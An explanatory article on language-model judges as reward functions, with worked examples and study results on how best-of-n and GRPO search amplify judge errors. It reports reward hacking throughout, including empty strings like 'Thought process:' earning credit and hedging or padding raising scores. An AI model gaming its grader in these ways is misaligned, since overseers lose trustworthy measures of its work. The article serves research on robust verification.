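# Language-model judges as reward functions: how search exploits them and which fixes hold

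## How a language model's grade becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade another model's answers. They use the grades for selection and for reinforcement learning. In selection, a model writes several answers and the user gets the one with the highest grade. In reinforcement learning, each answer a model writes during training gets a number, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In both uses, the model that writes the answers is the *policy*. The *verifier* is whatever turns an answer into a reward. It can be a program, a judge, or a program that calls a judge.

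### Tasks without an exact checker

A program can grade some tasks. When DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the policy had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a box so that a script could compare it with the known answer. A compiler and prepared test cases checked its solutions to competition programming problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models, which are networks trained to output a score, for these tasks because it had found that a policy could exploit them in large-scale training.

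No script of that kind can grade medical advice, a contract summary or a research report. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the quality of an open-ended answer in medicine or science depends on its correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. For general questions, DeepSeek-AI used learned reward models instead, and it built the one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its language models had compared. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Gym training library recommends a program wherever exact matching or executable tests will do, because a program is faster, cheaper and more stable. A judge is for qualities that are easier to describe in instructions than to check with a program.

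Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, have increased the demand for language-model judges. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies investment-banking tasks in which a verifier must compare written criteria with the files an agent delivers and the changes it has made to its environment. Judges are therefore used where no more exact check exists, which is also where a wrong grade is hardest to notice.

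### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to the same question, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A script pasted each answer into a judge prompt and sent it to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In the simplest version, the prompt contained only the question, the answer and a request for an overall integer rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed machine-readable format. The script extracted the rating and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The training algorithm then made the better-rated answers more likely and the worse-rated ones less likely. A full run took 300 steps.

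In the middle of this cycle, ordinary code turns the judge's text into a number, and that code can introduce its own errors. One of NVIDIA's examples trains a policy not to refuse harmless requests. The judge must end its assessment with one of two labels, for "complied" or "refused". The script uses the first label it finds and returns 1 for "complied", 0 for "refused", or 0.5 if it finds neither. An answer that leaves the judge's verdict unreadable therefore gets a higher reward than a plain refusal. NVIDIA also warns against treating a failed call to the judge as a verdict, and its library sets such cases aside.

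In this set-up, the policy update uses only the judge's score, such as a 7, even if the judge wrote three careful paragraphs of reasoning before it.

### What the judge sees, and what it returns

Some judges grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model, while others see only the question and the answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of judge, and another with a judge that received a list of criteria derived from the reference. They tested the policies on held-out examples from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The policy trained without a reference scored 23.9%, the one trained with a reference scored 31.7%, and the one trained with the derived criteria scored 35.9%. In the paper's main comparison, gpt-4o-mini graded both the training and test answers, so some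 of the gains may reflect a closer fit to that one judge. This probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because criteria-based training also beat reference-free grading on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms.

Such a list of criteria, each with a weight, is a *rubric*. The judge gives the answer a score s for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K, where w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K = 1.

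*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the same weighted sum as the basic form of a rubric reward. Dividing each raw weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1, so rewards stay comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty. An exact checker is the special case of one criterion with weight 1.

The scores can be binary (met or not met), as in most of the work above, or lie on a scale. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge grades every criterion from 0 to 4 and a script divides the grade by 4. Either way, R is usually a *continuous reward*, a grade between 0 and 1 rather than a single pass or fail. Rubrics may also list faults. Mahmoud and colleagues give each fault a negative weight and add the weight's absolute value to the reward when the fault is absent.

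A looser way to use a rubric is to show the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, but nobody can see how much each criterion counted toward the grade.

A weighted average lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their rubrics, with instructions to label a criterion "essential" if omitting it would make the answer invalid. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, and the recommended dose is an essential criterion. Under the weights they used for explicit averaging (1.0 for essential criteria, less for the others), an answer that fails on the dose but meets the other six criteria still gets 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81, even though it is invalid by the rubric's own definition. A criterion is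 *load-bearing* if failing it makes an answer worthless whatever else the answer does well.

### A contract summary

Suppose a user wants a summary of a supply contract. Clause 14.2 lets either side end the contract on 90 days' notice, and the user needs that figure to get out before the next renewal. The rubric gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct notice period and 0.2 each to completeness, clarity and citing the clause. The summary has to get the notice period right, because an error could tie the user to the contract for another year, however well the summary reads.

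The policy writes four summaries. The judge grades three of them correctly but accepts the wrong notice period in summary C.

| Summary | Contents | Correct rubric grade | Judge's grade | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 days; complete; cites clause 14.2; hard to read | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 90 days; clear; omits the payment terms and the clause number | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 30 days; complete; clear; cites clause 14.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
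| D | "Reasonable notice"; clear; incomplete; no clause number | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The judge's grade is the *proxy reward*, the number that training or selection optimizes. The *true reward* is the quality the designer wants. Here it is zero for any summary without the right notice period and equals the rubric grade for all others. A *false positive* is credit that an answer does not deserve, either overall or on one criterion, such as the credit C received for its notice period. If summaries with a wrong figure next to the right clause number reliably earn high grades, they are an *exploit*. The policy's *propensity* for the exploit is how often it writes such summaries before any training. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward through exploits instead of better summaries.

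C's grade of 1.0 exceeds its true worth for two reasons. The judge's mistake accounts for 0.4. The other 0.6 comes from the rubric, which would give that much to a worthless summary even if the judge were perfect. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of the verifier from limitations of the rubric's design, and the two need different fixes.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the answer, and random noise. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training while the average true reward stays flat or falls. This definition is stricter than the one above because it excludes a policy that learns some real skill along with some exploits. Someone deciding whether to trust a reward would surely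 still want to detect that mixed case.

The true reward is known only in constructed examples, so researchers usually measure quality with a *reference panel* of stronger judges whose grades are never used as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models from different companies, and treated them as a better reference but not as the truth. Measured against the panel's majority vote, gpt-4o-mini gave unearned credit in 10.3% of its criterion judgements on medical answers and 19.8% on scientific ones. The same model supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

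### From grades to an update

Many of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token (word or piece of a word) of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Two further terms in the algorithm restrain the size of each update and the policy's drift from an earlier version of itself.

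The judge's grades for the four summaries have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, which gives advantages of 0.51 for A, −0.17 for B, 1.18 for C and −1.52 for D. Training pushes hardest towards C, which has the wrong notice period, and it pushes away from B, which has the right one. Without the judge's mistake, A would have the largest advantage, but C would tie with B at 0.23 despite its error, because the rubric gives them the same grade.

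A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the subtraction removes the error. Only errors that favour some answers over others matter. If all the answers in a group get the same grade, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. (In practice, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.) The division also magnifies small differences. When three of four answers tie and the fourth does better, the fourth has an advantage of about 1.73 whether it leads by half the scale or by 0.02, so a slight bias in the judge can determine a whole update if the answers are otherwise alike.

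### Four ways to search for a high grade

GRPO is a form of *model-free search*, which is any search that uses only the judge's scores, with no model of how the judge arrives at them and no gradients through the judge. Such a search can't distinguish C's 1.0 from a deserved 1.0, so it tends to amplify the judge's errors. Four forms matter in practice, and they have different requirements for the judge.

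Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a judge's grades as a reward. The policy writes n answers, the judge grades each once, and the answer with the highest grade is selected. *Reward Engine* (2026) selects among an agent's candidate outputs this way, with a reward that stays frozen during use. Best-of-n only needs the judge to rank the right answer first, so the size of the gaps between grades doesn't matter. However, a judge that gives most answers an 8 out of 10 will produce ties that leave the choice to chance.

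Hill climbing starts from one answer, changes something, keeps the change if the grade rises, and repeats. It needs grades fine enough to register a small edit and consistent enough that a rise isn't just noise. A pass-or-fail judge rarely shows whether an edit helped, because a failing answer still fails after nearly every edit.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of answers. Each round, it discards the lowest-graded ones and replaces them with altered or combined versions of the survivors. The judge has to rank the population reasonably well and use little compute, since every generation requires more grading. A single grade that is wrong by chance matters less than in hill climbing, because several good answers usually survive each round.

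Policy-gradient training, such as GRPO, changes the policy itself. It needs numerical grades and not just a ranking, because the advantages depend on how far apart the grades are, and the grades within each group must vary. It also needs a great many grades, though these can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge cost of roughly $12 for a small run of 50 training steps with about seven criteria per prompt.

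The "gradient" in the method's name is taken through the policy, not the judge, so the method still counts as model-free. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does take a gradient through the judge. It computes how much each token of the answer contributed to the verdict and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. This requires access to the judge's internal workings, which commercial interfaces normally don't provide.

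Policy-gradient training also differs from the other methods in that it changes the policy. Best-of-n may give one user summary C, but it leaves the policy unchanged. Training on C's advantage makes the policy more likely to write the wrong notice period in later contract summaries, including those that no judge grades.

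## Why search against a score finds the judge's errors

The judge in the contract example misgraded one summary out of four, and that summary won. The search made this more likely, because keeping the highest-scoring answer favours answers the judge overrates as well as good ones. How much it favours each depends on the size and distribution of the judge's errors.

### Quality plus error

Let the judge's score be S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality and E is the judge's error. Suppose that, across the policy's possible answers to a prompt, Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

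The policy writes 100 answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Q and E have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The winner is therefore on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the judge overrates it by the same amount.

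This judge is unbiased in the usual sense, since its errors average zero over all the answers. Among the winning answers, however, the errors average above zero, so the winning score suggests twice the improvement that took place.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that quality and error contribute to the winning score in proportion to their variances. If the errors have half the standard deviation of quality, quality supplies 80% of the winning score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, express the same result through the correlation ρ between score and quality. The winner's expected quality is ρ times that of the candidate a perfect judge would pick from the same set. In the example, ρ is 0.707, so the winner's expected quality is 0.707 × 2.51, which is again 1.77.

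Under these assumptions, more search always helps, but slowly. The highest-scoring of 10 answers gains 1.09 standard deviations of quality, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 gains 2.29. This judge needs about 40 answers to match a perfect judge choosing among 10.

If the correlation is zero, selection does no better than picking at random, and if it is negative, selection does worse. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a possible case from question answering. A judge choosing among four candidate answers got 10% of questions right, while a majority vote got 20% and always taking the first candidate got 13.3%. With only 30 questions, though, the gap between the judge and the first candidate is a single question.

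### Rare errors that are larger than any difference in quality

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Now suppose a second judge grades every answer exactly right except the one in 1,000 that follows a certain pattern. Those answers get a score of 10, although their true quality is 0, the average. On a random sample of answers, this judge looks much better than the noisy one, because its scores correlate with quality at 0.95 rather than 0.71.

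| Candidates | Noisy judge: winner's quality | Judge with one exploit: chance that the exploit appears | Winner's quality | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 | 7.5 |
| 4,096 | 2.56 | 98% | 0.06 | 9.9 |

The chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches about 98% at 4,096. A single exploit is enough to win the selection, because no honest answer scores near 10. The second judge gives better results up to about 100 candidates. Beyond that, the answers it selects get worse while their scores keep rising, and at 4,096 candidates almost all the benefit of selection is gone.

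Training routinely draws this many answers. With 16 answers per question, 300 steps produce 4,800 answers even if each step uses only one question, and an exploit with a propensity of one in 1,000 then has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once. When it appears, GRPO reinforces it strongly. If the other 15 answers in its group tie at a lower score, the exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. However, the policy doesn't always learn an exploit that appears. Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judge in eight experimental settings, and in two of them the policy never learned to exploit it. How often a policy is exposed to an exploit helps predict whether it learns that exploit.

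The general condition for this kind of failure is that the judge's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens to quality when a search accepts only answers that score above a rising threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of the accepted answers returns to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound.

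Normal and heavy-tailed errors differ in how an answer is most likely to reach a very high score. With normal errors, an error of 10 is far less probable than an error of 5 together with a quality of 5, so high scores usually contain some of each. With heavy-tailed errors, a single enormous error is more probable than a moderately large error combined with moderately high quality. As the search covers more answers, the winner is increasingly just the one with the largest error, and its quality approaches that of an answer picked at random.

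Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one they found had a modest reward and was very improbable under the original model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have moved far from the original model while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

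A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't make an unbounded error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe in their theorems. The failure in the table can still happen, because it only requires an error that is large compared with the differences between honest answers, and an error on a bounded scale can be as large as the scale itself. The judge gave summary C the highest possible grade, though the summary's true reward was zero.

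Light tails don't guarantee safety either if error and quality are related. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that grades very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, a search for ever-higher scores ends up selecting middling answers, because a large error on one of them is more probable than exceptional quality. A judge that grades polished but mediocre answers erratically might behave like this.

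### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect carefully in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for the truth. They had it compare pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

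They needed a measure of how far a search had gone, and chose the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the distribution of answers has shifted away from the original policy's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 candidates. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

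The coefficient α gives the initial benefit of optimization and β the rate at which it decays. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and it falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score falls back to its starting value only at about 2.7 (e) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

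Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimized further against them before its gold score fell. Larger policies started with higher gold scores and gained less, but their scores peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, a common precaution, had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

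Independent, normally distributed error can't produce such a decline, because it only slows the climb. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view mathematically. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspected that error and quality are not independent, and that answers with high errors also have features that make them worse.

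The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and its numbers should not be applied to present-day judges. Its proxies were trained reward models, not prompted language models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most of the order of √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence. More search therefore stops helping once it has used up the information in the data. Consistent with this bound, the best achievable gain in experiments with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt grew roughly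 as √log M, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. A prompted judge has no M of its own, but the same reasoning suggests that its ability to tell answers apart limits how much search is useful.

### What a continuous scale adds

A search can reach a high score faster when the judge grades on a continuous scale than when it returns only pass or fail. Suppose the grade depends on ten independent yes-or-no features of an answer, such as whether it has headings, cites a clause number or expresses confidence. If each feature adds 0.1, a hill climber that changes one feature at a time reaches the maximum in about ten trials. If the judge instead passes an answer only when all ten features are present, an answer with nine of them gets the same result as an answer with none. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024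 combinations, so random guessing needs about 1,024 draws on average to find the right one. With 20 features, hill climbing on the continuous scale takes about 20 trials, while random guessing under pass or fail takes about a million.

A score that rewards partial progress helps search find both real virtues and exploits, and a designer can't get that help for one without the other. In GRPO with pass/fail scoring, if one answer in 1,024 passes, more than 98% of groups of 16 contain no pass, and the policy learns nothing from them.

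A pass mark also changes what a long search selects. Suppose the second judge in the table, which has a single exploit, returns only "pass" for scores above 2 and "fail" otherwise. About 2.3% of answers pass on their actual quality and 0.1% pass through the exploit, so roughly 4% of passing answers are exploits. A random passing answer has an expected quality of 2.27, whether the policy wrote 1,000 answers or 4,096. With the full scale, picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers gave an expected quality of 0.06. The pass mark helps because a 3 and a 10 both become "pass", so the search can't select for the 10.

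This protection has limits. If a binary judge accepts the wrong notice period, it gives summary C full credit, and a policy that already writes such summaries doesn't need gradual score improvements to reach them. Training may also undo part of the benefit, because it can reinforce a trick that works on every prompt each time, while honest answers have to differ between prompts.

Binary judgements often turn back into a continuous reward. This happens most often through a rubric, since the weighted average of ten pass-or-fail criteria is an additive score that a hill climber can exploit. Averaging repeated votes has a similar effect. If a small edit raises an answer's chance of passing from 30% to 50%, a single verdict may well not show the improvement, but over 16 verdicts the expected number of passes rises from about 5 to 8. Policy-gradient training does this averaging even with one verdict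 per answer, provided the judge's verdicts vary from call to call. Over thousands of samples, a kind of answer that passes 50% of the time earns more reward than one that passes 30% of the time.

Designers can also make a coarse grade finer on purpose. *TrustJudge* (2025) averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely one. The paper presents this as a way to preserve information, and it does. If the judge gives one answer a 4 with 90% probability and a 5 with 10%, that answer scores 4.1. Another answer with a 60–40 split scores 4.4, though the usual method would give both a 4. A search can also use these finer differences to find small changes that raise the score.

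### Narrow spreads and identical grades

A judge that gives nearly every answer about 0.8 can still be exploited, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the grades, which magnifies small differences. Five answers with grades of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 get advantages of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Grades of 0.80, 0.805, 0.81, 0.815 and 0.82 give the same advantages. If the judge gives an extra hundredth or two for confident phrasing, the policy gets as strong a push towards confident phrasing as it would get towards correctness from a judge that used the whole scale.

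Some narrow spreads contain only noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's grade as the true reward plus independent normal noise and works out when GRPO gives an answer's advantage the correct sign. In a group of 16 answers where the noise is as large as the true spread, an answer one standard deviation better than the group's average gets a negative advantage about 15% of the time. If the noise is ten times as large, this rises to 46%. Such noise wastes updates but tends to cancel over many prompts, so it does less harm than a consistent preference of the same size, which doesn't cancel.

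In the extreme case, a judge gives every output the same grade. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a judge that came close to this in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained one model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model used to solve the problem. Half of the reward was whether the solution passed its tests, and the other half was a quality grade for the reasoning multiplied by how much the reasoning had improved the second model's success rate. In one version, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model supplied the quality grade, and it gave the maximum of 1.0 to 573 of 600 logged samples.

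Their lemma shows what follows if a judge gives every answer in a group the same grade c. Let q be the second model's chance of success with a given piece of reasoning and q₀ its chance without any. The expected reward is then

½(1 + c)q − ½cq₀.

The second term is the same for the whole group and the factor in front of q is positive, so the reward ranks the answers as q alone would, and the judge adds nothing. The results roughly fit this prediction. On code problems, the system with the prompted judge averaged 51.5%, against 52.3% for training on test results alone. The average was 54.9% with a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell good reasoning from subtly flawed reasoning on the same problem.

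If such a judge had supplied the entire reward, its saturation would have mattered more. If each answer independently has a 95.5% chance of getting the top grade, about 48% of groups of 16 contain only top grades and give no signal. In many of the other groups, the whole update depends on one answer that got a lower grade, whether or not it deserved one.

### How the argument holds up in tests

The best evidence for binary grading comes from *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges that compare an answer with a reference. Two models answered questions from two difficult exam-style benchmarks, first normally and then with one of three simple manipulations: padding the answer, hedging among several answers when unsure, or stating the correct answer first and contradicting it later. Four judges graded every answer, once as correct or incorrect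 and once on a scale from 0 to 1.

The manipulations lowered average scores in almost every comparison. The exception was a 2-billion-parameter judge that was far too generous in general. Binary grading was also harder to manipulate than continuous scoring. On the harder benchmark, hedging turned a failing answer into a passing one in at most 9% of cases, while on the continuous scale it raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases.

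The two measures are not quite comparable, because on the continuous scale any increase counted as a success, even from 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the increases may also have been deserved, since the rewritten answer could be closer to the truth. But a hill climber can use even small increases. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge and Qwen2.5-7B answering quantitative questions, hedging raised the continuous score in 49% of cases, while with binary grades it succeeded in 1%. The average continuous score hardly changed, because other answers lost about as much. A search that kept the increases and discarded the losses would have raised the score steadily.

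The study doesn't show that judges can withstand search. Khatore and colleagues applied each manipulation once, with a fixed prompt, and never used the scores to choose the next attempt. Their judges could also see the right answer, which a judge of open-ended work often can't.

Reddy M and Karmakar let an adversary use the judge's scores. A language model wrote code, a judge graded it without running it, and the model saw the grade and tried again, over four revisions. The grade fell from 0.679 to 0.567, when it should have risen if judges were easy to persuade. The code's performance on its tests also fell, from 0.878 to 0.733. In an earlier attempt, they told a model to write subtly wrong code that would look right, but most of the code it wrote was correct.

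This is evidence against the idea that any feedback from a judge quickly leads to an exploit. But four revisions are very few, and a search that keeps its best version so far can't end with a lower score than it started with, as long as the judge grades the same text the same way each time. The trial tested whether a model could work out from a few grades how to raise its score, which is a different skill from producing many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

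Mechanical search did succeed against a much weaker verifier in the same paper, a simple statistical model that predicted a short program's score from its tokens. At each step, the search tried 16 small changes and moved to the best-scoring one. It plateaued within about 15 steps, with programs that gave the right output on only 18% of test cases. When the same search used the actual test results as its score, its programs gave the right output on 87%.

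The paper also shows where the simple theory fails. Reddy M and Karmakar preregistered the prediction that correlation would determine how much of a perfect verifier's performance a weaker one achieves, and it was wrong in both directions. A learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of that performance at 4,096 candidates, which is consistent with search exploiting structure in its errors. Language-model judges with a correlation of only 0.12 achieved 74% at 32 candidates. Their grades were coarse and bunched near the top, which lowers the correlation, but they still ranked the best answers fairly well. Heavy selection also did not always reduce quality. With very short programs, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then collapsed. In a richer set of programs, the weak verifier's results levelled off and a stronger verifier's kept improving up to 4,096.

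Selection alone exploited language-model judges that the adversaries had failed to exploit. Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 attempts at each coding problem, none written to deceive, and looked for the one that the weaker judge overrated most. On average, the judge overrated that attempt by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 13% of the problems where the attempts differed in quality, the 32 included code that the judge graded at 0.8 or higher although its test score was 0.2 or lower. These are worst cases, which Reddy M and Karmakar could identify only because they had the test results. A search that uses only the judge's grades won't always select them, but it did select worse code more often as the pool grew. On one benchmark, the weaker judge's choices achieved 84% of the best possible test score with two candidates and 73% with 32.

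A stronger judge lost much less, falling from 86% to 82%, and that drop could be due to chance. But its worst overratings were larger than the weaker judge's, averaging 0.63. Part of that difference may reflect how generously each judge grades overall, but the stronger judge still made large errors that a longer search could find.

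## Where judges fail on the criteria that matter most

Judges tend to make more errors on correctness, which is often the most important criterion in a rubric. This is a more serious problem than errors spread evenly over all the criteria, which would be tolerable.

A judge can decide whether a contract summary is clear by reading the summary alone, and whether it cites a clause by looking for a clause number. Checking that the notice period is correct is harder, because "30 days" reads just as well as "90 days". The judge has to find the notice clause in the contract, make sure that no other clause overrides it, and compare the figures. In other tasks it needs a reference answer, background knowledge or a calculation. Checking correctness can take nearly as much work as the task itself, and a judge that skips this work still returns a confident verdict.

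In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases, each with a model's output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output met it. They tested 18 judges and reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. On long research reports, the judges averaged 93.8% on format, 90.4% on dates and numbers, 88.8% on facts and 87.8% on logic, excluding one small older model that did little better than guessing. Their error rate was about twice as high on logic as on format.

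The best judge on these reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did as well on logic as on format, so the gap isn't inevitable. But everyday rubrics are probably harder to grade than the ones in this test, because Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Judges did worse on the records of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens. In one record, an agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secrets and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, but the judge passed it for keeping the key secret.

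Surface features are easy for judges to grade, but subjective qualities can be harder to grade than correctness. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three human raters on questions about culture. On task quality, which the paper treats as verifiable, agreement between judges and humans was 88% of the agreement among the humans. On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%.

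Many rubrics avoid the difficulty by rewarding an answer for mentioning something rather than for being right. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for the presence of some content or feature. Only 8.6% was for correctness that the judge had to verify or for the absence of something undesirable. A judge can grade "states the notice period" very reliably, and summary C meets that criterion because it states 30 days.

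### Credit for empty answers

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, even when they have the correct answer for comparison. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the correct answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after it, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

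Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings as answers to questions from five datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

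| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and dataset | Agreement with humans (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

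The last column gives each judge's agreement with humans on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The agreement test could not detect this because ordinary answers are not empty.

Developers trained Omni-Judge and General-Verifier specifically to check answers, but both could still be fooled. Errors also varied widely with the string and the dataset. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the olympiad questions but "Solution" for only 0.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space on one general dataset but accepted it for 57.7% of questions on a mathematical one. Someone who tried a few strings on a single dataset could easily miss the problem.

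Larger judges were not reliably better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions combined fairly low false-positive rates with good agreement, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the question itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and marks the answer correct on that basis. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. On a general reasoning dataset, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

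These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But the weakness also appeared outside one laboratory's prompts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that in mathematics, simple patterns could badly undermine both general-purpose judges and specially trained ones. A developer can block a lone colon with a length check. Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge to reject nearly all of their strings, but wrong answers that look like right ones are harder to block.

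### Judging correctness without a reference

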